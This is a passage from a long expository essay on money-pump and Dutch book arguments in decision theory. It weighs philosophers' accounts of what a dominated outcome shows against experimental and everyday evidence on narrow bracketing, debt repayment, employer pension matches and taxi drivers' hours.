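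Leaving savings out of the total is hard to justify for someone deciding about their own money. But a narrower total may be right for an experiment participant who wants only to do well in the experiment, or for a trader whose bonus depends on one account. On that total, refusing a favourable bet is undominated.

### Kind and size

Background risk changes what kind of mistake the refusal is but doesn't make it more expensive. Refusing an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 costs fifty cents on average, whether or not the refusal is dominated. Choosing A and D in the earlier experiment costs only ten pence, even though it is a very clear mistake.

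An undominated choice can cost far more. Suppose shares return 6% a year on average after inflation, a safe bond returns 1%, and someone puts $10,000 in the bond for forty years. They end up with about $14,900, while the shares would have grown to about $102,900 on average. The bond was undominated as long as the shares had some chance of ending below $14,900. People who check their returns often and mind each loss may choose the bond, even if they would prefer the shares when shown only the results after forty years.

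Measuring an undominated loss requires the agent's preferences. One measure is the sure sum the agent would find as good as the best combination it passed up. For the colleague who counts a lost dollar as four gained ones, the hundred bets are worth a sure $4,999.54, so refusing them cost him that much. The CARA person who made the same hundred refusals lost nothing.

Rabin and Weizsäcker study dominated choices because they are mistakes under any sensible preferences. They say that a full analysis of welfare losses would need to account for the preferences people seem to have and all the choices they face. But a dominated choice that loses only ten pence is enough to show that people make mistakes.

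### The money pump index

When the joint outcome is dominated, the loss can be measured in money. In 2011 the economists Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed doing this for ordinary shopping.

Suppose a household buys one apple and two oranges in a week when apples cost $1 and oranges $2. The next week the prices are reversed, and it buys two apples and one orange. It spends $5 each week. If it had bought the second basket in the first week and the first basket in the second, it would have spent $4 each week and brought home the same fruit in total. A trader who did the opposite of the household could collect the $2 difference. The index divides this difference by the household's total spending, giving $2/$10, or 20%.

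Echenique and colleagues use the trader only to define the index, and take no position on whether anyone really exploits shoppers this way. They calculated the index for 494 American households, using two years of supermarket records grouped into four-week periods. Of these households, 396 made at least one set of purchases that the index counts. The typical loss on such a set was about 6% of what the household spent on food in the periods involved, or $12.80 at the average monthly food bill of $213. The records didn't fully capture coupons, and the researchers couldn't statistically rule out that price errors caused all of the apparent losses.

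Even for these losses, the size depends on the measure. An older index, by the economist Sydney Afriat, measures how much of each budget we would have to treat as wasted to remove the inconsistency. It depends only on the smallest proportional saving in a cycle of purchases, while the money pump index adds up the savings at every step. By Afriat's index, the typical loss for the same households is a little over 2%.

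A household's tastes may also change between purchases. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) describes a consumer who buys one unit each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2. Swapping the two baskets would have saved $2 in total. But the consumer has done nothing odd if the goods are festive and the second purchase was for a holiday. Echenique and colleagues' index ignores this case because it counts a cycle only if the consumer could have afforded the next basket at every step. The index can still count changes in taste when the baskets cost about the same.

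More importantly, this kind of measure can understate a consumer's losses. Lanier and colleagues prove that the most money a trader could extract from a set of purchases equals the waste under whichever well-behaved utility function makes that waste smallest. If the consumer's actual preferences are different, they may have lost much more. A household that spends half its food budget on things it regrets eating can score zero, provided it does so consistently. The saver with the bond would also score zero, because no rearrangement of the same purchases would have made them cheaper.

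## If the combined result is dominated, what exactly is at fault?

Suppose three people each ended up £20 worse off than they could have been. One has circular preferences and paid a dean to hold on to a contract. Another judged two gambles separately and picked a dominated pair. The third sold a chair for £100 to a dealer who knew that a collector would pay £120.

A dominated result can come from the agent's preferences, from its way of choosing, or from the limits of what it knows and can work out. These are different kinds of failure, and the chair seller may not have made a mistake at all. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that the preferences are at fault, so they have to rule out the other two sources. Gustafsson therefore assumes that the agent knows every offer in advance and can reason backwards from the last one.

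We can often find what is at fault by changing one thing and seeing whether the loss goes away. The chair seller would avoid the loss just by hearing about the collector, and the person with the two gambles would avoid it just by adding up the totals. The candidate in the Upfront Money Pump already knows every offer and looks ahead, but still pays.

### Good preferences, applied one choice at a time

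The person with square-root utility took a sure £26 in one choice and a gamble in the other. The opposite choices would have given them £22 more at the same risk.

In each decision, this person ranks the options consistently and obeys every axiom of expected utility theory. Rabin and Weizsäcker credit Peter Wakker with the general point that obeying the axioms choice by choice doesn't by itself make someone rational in the way people associate with the theory. The fault lies in applying the rule to each decision separately. The person could avoid the loss by applying the same rule to the totals, without changing their preferences.

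This person's mistake is to score part of an outcome as if it were all of it. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. For someone who just wants money, that means the total, so £26 isn't the whole outcome when another payoff is on the way. This answers the objection that the person really does care about each payoff separately and so has odd preferences after all.

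Listing all four joint results from gambles A to D, as suggested earlier, tests this reply. When Rabin and Weizsäcker showed people such a list in the laboratory, nobody picked A and D.

Judging risks separately isn't always a mistake, though. Rabin and the economist Botond Kőszegi have argued that people may care about good and bad news about their future wealth as well as the wealth itself. Someone like that might reasonably refuse Samuelson's bet every morning for a hundred days, because each bet brings its own chance of bad news. This doesn't justify choosing A and D, because both gambles settle at the same time, so the news arrives all at once.

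### Deciding everything at once

Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that if an agent is good at logic and arithmetic and prefers to be better off, a trader can use any of the standard schemes to exploit it only if it decides the issues one by one. He calls an agent that decides this way disunified. A unified agent would make a single choice among all the possible combinations, including later decisions.

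Even the candidate with circular preferences would avoid a dominated result this way. The possible results are the full, associate and assistant professorships, and the full professorship less $20. The candidate has no favourite among the first three, since for each one they prefer another. But they can still reject the full professorship less $20, because they prefer the full professorship to it and to everything they like less than it. They keep the $20 whichever of the three contracts they choose.

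Rabinowicz concludes that these arguments support conditional advice: if you decide separately, you should not have circular preferences. This advice matters more when the choices come at different times. Comparing whole combinations is fairly easy when all the offers are made at once, but over months or years the combinations multiply, and people may not be able to control their later choices. The philosopher Isaac Levi took the opposite view, that only arguments about simultaneous offers have any force.

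If we read the arguments as conditional advice, we can read the earlier theorem about correlated gambles the same way, as advice to be risk neutral if you decide separately. Yet few people would conclude that risk aversion is irrational. So a separate decider's losses aren't enough to show that its preferences are irrational.

Someone who applies the square-root rule to totals, knows what is coming and works backwards from the last decision will avoid dominated results. The candidate does all of that and still ends up with a dominated result, unless they can also make themselves stick to a plan.

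Gustafsson doesn't think that sticking to a plan rescues the preferences. When the dean makes the last offer, the candidate still prefers the assistant professorship, and Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to act against your own preference. In his view, having made a plan is no reason to carry it out if you now want something else. If the candidate changes their preferences to fit the plan, they escape the pump, but Gustafsson takes that as a sign that the original preferences were faulty.

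### Are acceptable bets acceptable together?

Dutch book arguments rely on a package principle, which says that an agent that would accept each of several bets on its own should accept them all together. Without it, someone's willingness to pay 51 cents for a rain ticket and 51 cents for a no-rain ticket doesn't imply that they should pay $1.02 for both.

Frederic Schick, in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), denied the principle that the value of a package of bets is the sum of the values of its parts, as Henry Kyburg had in 1978. The value of a bet can depend on what else you hold.

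Schick is right about this, at least as a general rule. Suppose someone thinks rain is exactly 50% likely but likes gambling enough to pay up to 51 cents for either ticket. Once they have paid 51 cents for the rain ticket, they will pay no more than 49 cents for the other, because the two together are just a certain $1. Their beliefs are consistent. If they did buy both at 51 cents because they considered each ticket alone, the fault would lie in how they choose, not in their beliefs.

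Without the package principle, a Dutch book argument loses only some of its conclusions. Two of the rules of probability need just one bet each:

- Certainties have a probability of 1. Someone who would sell a $1 ticket on a certainty for 95 cents loses five cents on that sale.
- Probabilities are never negative. Someone who puts a negative price on a ticket would pay another person to take it, and may have to pay out on it as well.

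The remaining rule is that if two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose someone prices tickets on the two events at x and y, and a ticket on "one or the other" at z, where z is less than x + y. A bookie sells this person the first two tickets and buys the combined one from them. The payouts cancel, so the person loses x + y − z whatever happens. But the loss requires all three bets, and someone who rejects the package principle can refuse one of them.

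The usual defence is to keep the stakes small. Rabinowicz thinks it reasonable to assume that, over moderate sums, each extra dollar is worth about the same to a person, which removes the effect of a taste for gambling. But he points out that we can't use expected utility theory to explain how someone bets if their beliefs break the rules of probability. The package principle then needs separate support, and adopting it comes close to assuming the argument's conclusion that the probabilities add up.

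Another defence appeals to consistency instead of money. A rain ticket plus a no-rain ticket is the same thing as a certain dollar, so anyone who values the pair at $1.02 and the dollar at $1 has valued one thing in two ways. That seems irrational, but the charge applies only to people who would pay $1.02 for the pair. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* defends the argument against Schick and Kyburg more cautiously. It claims more value for the argument than most critics do, but does not try to show that everyone must accept the conclusion.

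### Can a series of choices be irrational?

People who see both decisions on one sheet of paper can choose B and C. *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2015) considers choices that cannot be made at the same time. One example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a 20-year-old Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist and knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He can now sign a binding contract to give $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60, he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes.

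The two gifts would cancel out, so at both ages he would rather make neither than both. But at 20 he prefers to make the first gift whatever he does later, and at 60 he prefers to make the second whatever he did before. He therefore makes both and wastes $100,000.

Hedden argues that the nobleman's pair of gifts wasn't irrational, because rationality only applies to an agent's options, and your options at any time are the decisions you can make at that time. An option has to be something you can do and believe you can do. If a hiker doubts that they can ford a raging creek, it isn't irrational for them to look for another crossing, even if they would have made it. The nobleman at 20 can't decide what he will do at 60. Each gift was a sensible decision when he made it, and he never had the pair as an option.

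If he could bind his later self and knew it, the best decision at 20 would be to make the left-wing gift and rule out the right-wing one, and leaving the later choice open would be a mistake. So to tell whether he was irrational, we need to know what he thought he could commit himself to, as well as which gifts he made.

Hedden still suggests a direct argument against circular preferences. It makes sense to prefer X to Y only if you have more reason to want X than Y. You can't have more reason to want X than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X, so reasons can't support every preference in a cycle. He compares a predictably bad series of choices to a symptom, which may have any of several causes and may not indicate a disease.

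Other philosophers dispute his account of options, which requires that you are able to take your options and that they depend only on what is in your mind. *Options must be external* (2020) argues that these two requirements together leave nobody with any options, because there could always be something outside you that would stop you from making a given decision. The paper keeps the first requirement and drops the second. Even then, the two gifts together are not an option for the nobleman at 20, since he still can't control what he will do at 60.

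Gustafsson partly agrees. His money pumps don't cover the nobleman, because he assumes that preferences stay the same. He also defends a Principle of Rational Decomposition, which says that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, but its series of choices breaks a requirement of rationality, then at least one of those choices must be irrational. We can only choose at particular moments, so a rule we could break without being irrational at any moment could never guide us.

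Gustafsson thinks a series of choices can break a requirement of rationality, namely his Principle of Unexploitability. The candidate broke that principle without making a bad choice at any point, so he concludes that the candidate's preferences, which stayed the same throughout, must be at fault. Hedden doesn't accept that a series of choices can break a requirement of rationality.

It is much easier to accept for the candidate than for the nobleman, who at 60 is working against the aims he had at 20. The candidate wants the same things throughout, so nobody with different aims is to blame for the $20.

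### When neither option is better

Incomplete preferences are the hardest to place. Suppose a student has a place at medical school and could swap it for one at a music conservatoire, but has the preferential gap between medicine and music described earlier. Call the medical place A and the music place B. A-minus is the medical place less $10, which the student likes less than A. They know that two offers are coming:

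1. They can keep A or swap it for B.
2. If they swapped, they can keep B or swap it for A-minus.

If they refuse the first offer, they keep A. If they accept only the first, they have B. If they accept both, they have A-minus, although they could have kept A. Neither swap goes against their preferences, so they may end up with A-minus, but they don't have to.

Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, as in the Upfront Money Pump. The pump here is non-forcing because, although going along is never irrational, at some step the agent could also rationally refuse. A trader couldn't rely on it to make money, and might end up only swapping B for A.

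Thornley's policy for such agents is never to take an option they like less than one they have already turned down. The student has given up A, so under this policy they won't take A-minus and will keep B.

The policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows the offers, looks ahead, and has transitive preferences. Suppose the agent turns down X. Since it looked ahead, it must have seen some reachable result, Y, that it doesn't like less than X. The policy would conflict with the agent's preferences if it liked Y less than some forbidden result, Z. But Z is forbidden because the agent likes it less than X. If it also liked Y less than Z, then by transitivity it would like Y less than X, which it doesn't.

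Gustafsson puts the fault in the first swap. His argument goes as follows:

- A student who accepts both swaps has made an irrational series of choices.
- By Rational Decomposition, if their preferences are in order, at least one of the two swaps was irrational.
- It wasn't the second. By then A was gone, and the student doesn't like A-minus less than B.
- So it was the first. Since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent in fact does later, the first swap was irrational even if the student then keeps B.

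The third step relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. So the student's earlier chance to get A doesn't affect whether the present choice is rational.

So far, the student only has a reason to be careful and keep A. But Gustafsson then uses the same caution to build the Precaution Money Pump. The student starts with A and gets up to four offers, which stop once the student accepts one. A-minus-minus is the medical place less $20, and B-minus is the music place less $10. The student has no preference between any version of A and any version of B. The table starts with the last offer, as the student's reasoning does.

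| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing leads to | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | B-minus | A | Either |
| Third | B | A or B-minus | Accept |
| Second | A-minus-minus | B | Either |
| First | A-minus | A-minus-minus or B | Accept |

At the third offer, refusing might leave them with B-minus, which is worse than B, and couldn't leave them with anything they prefer to B, so they would accept. They would accept the first offer for the same reason. They pay $10 for a place they could have kept for free by refusing four times. This pump is forcing, and Gustafsson takes it to show that the incomplete preferences are themselves irrational.

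A student who follows Thornley's policy reasons differently at the fourth offer. Having already turned down B, they won't take B-minus, so refusing the third offer is safe. Likewise, if they have turned down A-minus, they won't take A-minus-minus at the second offer. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to A or B. They prefer A to A-minus and don't prefer A-minus to B, so they refuse, and the trader gets nothing.

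The disagreement is therefore about whether an option that is no longer available can still count against one that remains. Gustafsson says it can't. Thornley's agent has no preference between A and B-minus, so it can choose between them on any basis, including which options it has already refused. The objection that sticking to a plan means acting against your preferences therefore doesn't apply here.

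Gustafsson admits that his demand for caution can seem puzzling if the agent is certain which way it will break a tie. He replies that this would defeat his argument only if breaking the tie the other way were irrational, and Decision-Tree Separability implies that it isn't. But Thornley is asking whether advanced AI systems with incomplete preferences would end up with dominated results, and an agent that reliably follows the policy won't, whether or not rationality requires the policy.

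Thornley seems right about that. It is less clear whether incomplete preferences are irrational, because the caution in the third row is hard to accept. It requires the student to take up music in case they later take it up on worse terms, even though that later choice is entirely under their control.

The policy has a drawback. Once the student has given up A for B, they will always refuse A-minus, just like someone who prefers B to A-minus. As an agent turns down more options, it behaves more and more as if its preferences were complete. Thornley grants this, but thinks the shift might take a very long time or never fully happen.

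All of this assumes that the agent knows which offers are coming. Suppose the second offer would have been the medical place plus $10, but the student didn't know this and kept A. They missed out on $10, but they are no more to blame than someone who didn't buy a winning lottery ticket.

### Which case supports which charge

| Case | Fault it can support |
|---|---|
| Circular preferences, all offers known, Upfront Money Pump | Preferences, if a series of choices can be irrational |
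| Circular preferences, the dean's original three trades | Way of choosing, since looking ahead prevents the loss |
| A and D, or the square-root person's £22 | Way of choosing |
| One bet that is certain to lose | Beliefs |
| Several bets that are certain to lose only together | Beliefs if the package principle holds, otherwise way of choosing |
| The nobleman's two gifts | None at either age, unless he could have bound himself and knew it |
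| Incomplete preferences, two offers | Way of choosing: the first swap for Gustafsson, having no policy for Thornley |
| Incomplete preferences, Precaution Money Pump | Preferences if refused options can't count, otherwise way of choosing |
| A better offer the agent couldn't have known about | Lack of knowledge, which needn't be a fault |

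## Which kind of loss do people show in experiments and in ordinary life?

People show both kinds. In experiments with choices like A to D, between a quarter and three quarters of participants pick a dominated pair, and about nine in ten do in a more sensitive design. Dominated outcomes are harder to identify in ordinary life, where nobody has arranged the choices to make mistakes visible and it is harder to know what people want. Some households pay interest they could easily avoid, which looks like a dominated result, but in several of the best-known cases, whether the result is dominated depends on whether the household wanted something besides money.

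### The questionnaire in the laboratory

Tversky and Kahneman found that 73% of their students chose A and D when the amounts were large and imaginary, and 60% did so for small amounts of real money. When they offered the two totals as single gambles, everyone chose the better one.

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. The day before each session, they emailed participants to promise them £22 for turning up and warn them that they might also gain or lose money. They hoped that people would come to think of the £22 as theirs, so that a loss would feel real. Each participant was in one of four groups.

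| Group | People | A and C | A and D | B and C | B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real money, two decisions | 53 | 21% | 28% | 11% | 40% |
| Flat fee, two decisions | 44 | 16% | 34% | 9% | 41% |
| Flat fee, amounts 100 times larger | 48 | 15% | 54% | 8% | 23% |
| Real money, one list of four totals | 45 | 11% | 0% | 38% | 51% |

Real payment made little difference, since the gap between 28% and 34% could easily be chance. Larger imaginary amounts made more people choose A and D. The last row matters most, because those participants had the same money and odds available as the first group, and none of them chose the total that A and D produce.

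The experiment can detect dominance because its designers set the sure gain ten pence below the average of B and the sure loss exactly at the average of D. If the sure gain had been £2.60 instead, someone who judges each decision alone and chooses A and D would still choose them, with even more reason to choose A. But A and D together would then produce either a gain of £2.60 or a loss of £7.40, ten pence better than B and C in each case, so the same way of choosing would lead to the dominating pair.

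The 28% is the share of people who chose a dominated result in a problem designed to produce one. It doesn't measure how often narrow bracketing leads to a dominated result when the prices are not chosen for that purpose. In the earlier square-root example, only about 3% of randomly priced pairs would have led the person to a dominated result.

The experiment also misses many narrow bracketers, because people could choose any pair other than A and D whether they considered the two decisions together or separately. The 40% who chose B and D, for example, may have added up the totals and wanted the small chance of coming out £10 ahead, or they may just have liked each gamble on its own.

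### Larger stakes in a survey

Rabin and Weizsäcker also gave hypothetical choices to a representative sample of Americans and analysed the answers of 1,130 of them. Respondents had to read all their decisions before making any, and were told to choose as if every outcome would be paid.

The first example was the familiar one in dollars, with a sure gain of $240. The other three used gambles with even odds. In the second example, respondents could accept or turn down a gamble that would lose $500 or win $600. They could then take a sure loss of $500 or a gamble that would lose $1,000 or nothing. Turning down the first gamble and taking the second leads to a loss of $1,000 or no loss. Accepting the first gamble and taking the sure loss leads to a loss of $1,000 or a gain of $100.

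| Example | A and D pay | B and C pay | Average given up | Chose A and D in two decisions | Chose A and D from one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25%: +$240; 75%: −$760 | 25%: +$250; 75%: −$750 | $10 | 66% | 6% |
| 2 | 50%: $0; 50%: −$1,000 | 50%: +$100; 50%: −$1,000 | $50 | 50% | 29% |
| 3 | 50%: +$1,500; 50%: +$500 | 50%: +$1,600; 50%: +$500 | $50 | 50% | no such group |
| 4 | 50%: +$950; 50%: −$700 | 50%: +$950; 50%: −$550 | $75 | 40% | about 4% |

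In the third example every possible total is a gain, so a fear of losses can't influence anyone who adds up the results. Yet two thirds of respondents gambled in the decision that mentioned losses, and at least as many did so in the first two examples. In the fourth example, A and C together give a sure $200, which is also the highest average on offer, so anyone who dislikes risk and looks at totals should take it. 72% chose it from the list, but only about a third did when the same choices came as two decisions.

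Bracketing can't explain the 29% in the second example, because these respondents saw the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation, and offer two they call bad: the combination of A and D has fewer nonzero amounts, and a loss of $1,000 may look worse next to a gain of only $100.

Another possibility is that people dislike disappointment. This couldn't explain a preference for A and D in the first example, where B and C is the same gamble plus a sure $10. In the second example, though, B and C improves only the good result, so the gap between the good and bad results grows from $1,000 to $1,100. Someone who scores a gamble by its average minus some fraction of that gap will prefer A and D if the fraction is more than half. But they should then also turn down a free coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, because its average is $50 and its gap is $100, which gives a score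 below zero. It is hard to believe that 29% of Americans would do that. Some respondents probably didn't read carefully, and they would have made similar mistakes in the other version.

The fall in the dominated share between the two presentations is therefore a better measure of bracketing than the share itself. The fall is 60 percentage points in the first example and about 36 in the fourth, but only 21 in the second.

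### How many people choose narrowly?

Comparing two of the survey groups helps set an upper limit on the number of broad bracketers. Both groups faced the second and fourth examples, but one saw the second as separate decisions and the fourth as a list, while the other saw the reverse. Both groups therefore had the same sixteen combinations to choose from. A broad bracketer would choose the same combination in either group, and the groups were random samples, so each combination should be about equally popular among broad bracketers in both.

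Seven of the sixteen combinations are dominated. For each of the other nine, the share of people who bracketed broadly and chose it can't be higher than the smaller of its two shares. These smaller shares add up to 33%, so at most 33% of the choices could have come from people who looked at the totals and preferred more money to less, whatever their attitudes to risk.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also fitted a statistical model with two types of people. Broad bracketers combine their decisions, and narrow bracketers don't. Both types have the same attitude to risk, and both sometimes choose the worse option, more often when the difference between the options is small. The best fit has 11% broad bracketers and 89% narrow ones. A version with only narrow bracketers fits almost as well and correctly predicts 63% of the choices. With only broad bracketers, the model predicts 49%, compared with 45% for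 random guessing.

The assumption that everyone shares one attitude to risk is false, but it doesn't seem to drive the result. When the economists let broad and narrow bracketers have different attitudes, the estimated share of broad bracketers was still 11%. Schooling and skill at mathematics didn't make much difference either. The estimated share of broad bracketers was 21% among men and zero among women, but men chose dominated pairs about as often as women did, because the men who bracketed narrowly were more willing to gamble over losses.

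The earlier figure of $183 also comes from the fitted utility curve. According to the curve, someone could design a pair of choices, with payoffs between a loss of $1,550 and a gain of $2,500, that would cost the typical respondent at least about that much. That is more than twice the average loss in any of the four examples, but nobody offered respondents such a pair.

### A design that catches almost everyone

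Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, gave people choices that can leave them worse off even if they aren't cautious about gains and bold about losses. In one of their experiments, 99 students in Canada divided tokens between assets, and a single roll of a die determined all the payoffs. Assets A and C paid only on a roll of 1 to 3, and assets B and D only on a roll of 4 to 6.

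Students made one decision using two sheets. On the first, they divided 10 tokens between A, which paid $1 a token, and B, which paid $1.20. On the second, they divided 16 tokens between C and D, which each paid $1 a token. The experimenters had checked beforehand that each student could calculate the combined payment from both sheets.

| Tokens | Roll of 1 to 3 | Roll of 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in A, 6 in B; 8 in C, 8 in D | $12 | $15.20 |
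| 0 in A, 10 in B; 12 in C, 4 in D | $12 | $16 |
| 0 in A, 10 in B; 14 in C, 2 in D | $14 | $14 |

The top row was the most common answer, though the middle row pays the same on a low roll and 80 cents more on a high one. On each sheet, the top row looks like a sensible way to spread risk. But a token pays more in B than in D, while A and C pay the same. So anyone who wants money on both rolls should get as much of the high-roll money as possible from B and use the second sheet to balance it. Someone who does this and dislikes risk will choose the bottom row.

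Because one roll determines the payoffs on both sheets, this is statewise dominance, and no consistent level of risk aversion protects a narrow bracketer from it. Only 7 of the 99 students avoided a dominated total in both of the two-sheet decisions. Allowing for a one-token error raises that number to 8.

Ellis and Freeman also accepted answers within two tokens of the extreme, in case some students just dislike putting all their tokens in one place. This added only 3 students.

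In a second experiment, 102 students divided money between two strangers, with the same amounts as in the table. Most split it nearly equally on each sheet. The ten whom the economists classed as broad bracketers gave one stranger nothing and the other $12 on the first sheet, then $14 and $2 on the second. Each split looked unfair on its own, but both strangers received $14 in total. As in the first experiment, most of the other students could have given one stranger more without giving the other less.

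In a third experiment, another 101 students bought imaginary apples and oranges, and a published formula converted their fruit into cash. Only the cash mattered, so there was no doubt about what students wanted, and any shortfall from the best payment was a sure loss. In one two-sheet decision, a student who made the best choice on each sheet separately would have bought 7 apples and 12 oranges, worth $14.93. The same budget could have bought 10 of each, worth $16. Students classed as narrow bracketers lost $1.41 on average, and those classed as broad lost $0.29. In a decision with only one sheet, both groups lost three or four cents. So the narrow bracketers could find close to the best basket when one sheet contained all the fruit, but lost much more when they had to combine two.

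Unlike the questionnaire with A and D, these experiments can also show that someone is *not* a narrow bracketer. The same sheet sometimes appeared alone and sometimes with another, and a narrow bracketer should fill it in the same way both times. Across the three experiments, Ellis and Freeman classify 74% of participants as narrow bracketers, 13% as broad and 6% as something in between, while the rest fit no model well. The 13% is close to the survey's 11%, although the methods were very different.

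Telling people to look at everything first hardly helped. In an online version with 200 people, the experimenters told about half to examine both parts before choosing, and only two of the 200 were broad bracketers. Some participants saw the two parts on separate tabs, so the experimenters could record what they had opened. Of the 28 who had seen both parts before making their final choices in each two-part decision, 21 still bracketed narrowly. So failing to look can't be the whole explanation for narrow bracketing.

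The original problem has also survived a recent replication. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, reran seven studies of bracketing with 896 Americans and found support for six, including this one. They compared three versions of the problem:

- two separate decisions, as in the original;
- one choice between A with D and B with C, with the amounts still to be added up;
- one choice between the two totals.

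The middle version helps separate two possible difficulties, doing the arithmetic and coordinating two choices, because it keeps some of the arithmetic but removes the need to coordinate. Like the original, all three versions test whether people choose the better pair, so they detect dominance only in people whose tastes lead them to the dominated pair.

### Experiments in which nothing is dominated

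Other experiments show that people choose differently when their decisions are grouped differently, but do not show that the result is dominated. The best known is Gneezy and Potters's *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (1997). In each round, participants received 200 cents and decided how much to stake on a gamble with a two-thirds chance of losing the stake and a one-third chance of winning two and a half times as much. One group chose its stake and saw the result every round. The other group chose one stake for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. The first group staked about half its money, and the second about two thirds.

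Loss aversion can explain the difference, as it can with Samuelson's bets. A single round is worth playing if a lost cent counts less than 1.25 times as much as a gained one, and three rounds judged together are worth playing if it counts less than about 1.56 times as much. Someone who weighs losses 1.4 times as heavily as gains would therefore refuse the gamble when looking at one round and accept it when looking at three.

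But the people who staked less did not get a dominated result, because no plan that fixes the stakes in advance dominates another. If one plan stakes more in total, it has a higher average payoff, since each cent staked gains a sixth of a cent on average. It also has a worse worst case, since the person can lose everything they staked. If two plans stake the same total, they have the same average payoff, and a dominating plan always has a higher one.

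The group that chose every round gave up between five and six cents a round on average. Whether that was a mistake depends on how its members rank the totals. They had all the options that the other group had and were assigned at random, so the gap between the groups is good evidence that frequent review of results changes what people do. Even so, a very cautious person could stake nothing in either group and have no reason to regret it.

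The same is true of work. Fallucchi and Kaufmann paid online workers to decode strings of letters. Some workers chose between decoding 15 strings for one payment and 30 for a larger one. Others had to decode 15 strings and chose whether to decode 15 more for extra pay. The totals were identical, but in one scenario the workers who saw totals wanted an average of $2.88 for the additional 15 strings, while those who saw only the extra work wanted $2.07. The second group seems to have ignored how tired they would already be from the first 15.

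A worker who accepts $2.50 for the extra strings may regret it, but refusing wouldn't have dominated accepting, because the worker gets more money as well as more work. If neither option in a single choice dominates the other, adding the same work and the same pay to both can't change that. An experimenter would need a second choice with a different price to detect dominance here. For example, a worker who accepted 15 strings for $2.10 and refused another 15, no more tiring, for $2.80 could have done the same work for 70 cents more.

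### Money in the wrong place

People face prices like these outside the laboratory whenever they have two places to put the same money. Suppose a person with $100 in a savings account can have another $100 today or $110 in a month, and takes the $100. They could have spent the same amount today by using their savings, then refilled the account from the $110 and ended up with almost $10 more.

In *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, a working paper on how economists measure patience, participants' choices didn't follow market interest rates, even though the researchers paid them by instant bank transfer to make moving money as easy as possible. In *Intertemporal Choice Bracketing and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, Alem, Loeser and Mahajan (2024) gave people in Kenya experimental offers of money sooner or later alongside a savings product. Participants failed to shift money between the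 two even when they were economically equivalent.

Whether such a person ends up with a dominated result depends on what else they could do with their money. For someone with no savings and no cheap credit, taking the $100 today may be the best choice. Debts, savings and pensions raise the same question on a larger scale.

Suppose someone owes money on two credit cards, one charging 25% a year and the other 15%, and has £300 left after making both minimum payments. If they split it equally between the cards, they repay the same amount of debt as if they had put it all on the 25% card, but they pay about £15 a year more in interest.

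In *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?*, Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues (2019) studied linked records from people in Britain with several credit cards. People with two cards put only about half of their money above the minimum payments toward the card with the higher interest rate, though putting nearly all of it there would have minimized interest. The misallocation was no smaller when more money was at stake, so the effort of working out the best split doesn't seem to explain it. People tended to pay each card in proportion to what they owed on it. Someone who paid off a tenth of every bill as it arrived would produce that pattern without comparing interest rates.

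Wanting one fewer bill doesn't explain the pattern, because people with that aim would pay off the smallest balance first, and people who pay in proportion to their balances send the least money there. Some may want to keep room under the limit of one particular card, which could justify some of the payments, though probably not a pattern this widespread. Proportional repayment is about as close to a dominated result as everyday finance gets.

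Someone who keeps $1,000 in an account that pays 1% while owing $1,000 on a credit card at 15% loses about $140 a year. Gross and Souleles (2002) reported in *Do Liquidity Constraints and Interest Rates Matter for Consumer Behavior?* that over 90% of American card borrowers had some money in current or savings accounts, and that about a third had more than a month's income in them.

Most of the small sums are easy to explain, since people need money to pay the rent between paydays. The large ones are harder to explain, but having $1,000 in the bank and an equal debt isn't the same as having neither, because some bills can't go on a card and a bank can cut someone's credit limit just when they lose their job. The household might therefore be paying $140 a year for insurance against such problems. Self-control is another possible aim. If a couple know they will spend up to the card's limit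 whatever the balance, paying off the debt would leave them with no savings and, before long, the same debt.

If only the balance at the end of the year counts, the result is dominated. If ready cash counts as well, the result isn't dominated, but the household may still be paying too much for that cash. Someone with a month's income in the bank may well be, which would make the result merely suboptimal.

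Many American employers add to what workers pay into a retirement account, up to some limit. A worker who contributes less than the limit gives up some of the employer's money. For a young worker this isn't necessarily a dominated result, because money in the account is hard to withdraw for decades and they may need it now.

Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011), in *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, studied employees aged over 59½ at seven companies who could withdraw their 401(k) contributions at any time without a penalty and keep the employer match. They could have paid money in, collected the match and taken their money out, leaving their spending almost unchanged. At the average company, 36% didn't claim the full match, and they lost an average of $507 a year, or 1.6% of their pay.

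Liquidity can't explain that. The researchers also sent some employees a survey that explained what they were missing, but it had no statistically significant effect on contributions. The remaining explanation is the trouble of filling in forms. Avoiding that trouble would have to be worth $507 a year to someone who needs to do it only once or twice, which is hard to believe of so many people.

The loss is almost certainly dominated, but narrow bracketing may explain little of it. Someone who keeps meaning to fill in the form and never does may fully understand how the match and their pay combine.

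### Taxi drivers

New York taxi drivers are a harder case, because economists disagree about both what the drivers do and why. Drivers in the 1990s usually rented a cab for a twelve-hour shift and went home when they liked. In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), Camerer, Babcock and colleagues found that drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. They suggested that drivers aim for a certain income each day and stop when they reach it.

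Suppose a driver wants $180 a day, and earns $30 an hour on a busy day and $15 an hour on a slow one. They work six hours on the busy day and twelve on the slow one, for a total of $360. If they had worked nine hours each day, they would have earned $405 for the same eighteen hours. Camerer and colleagues estimated that drivers could have earned about 5% more by working the same number of hours every day, and about 10% more by working longer on good days.

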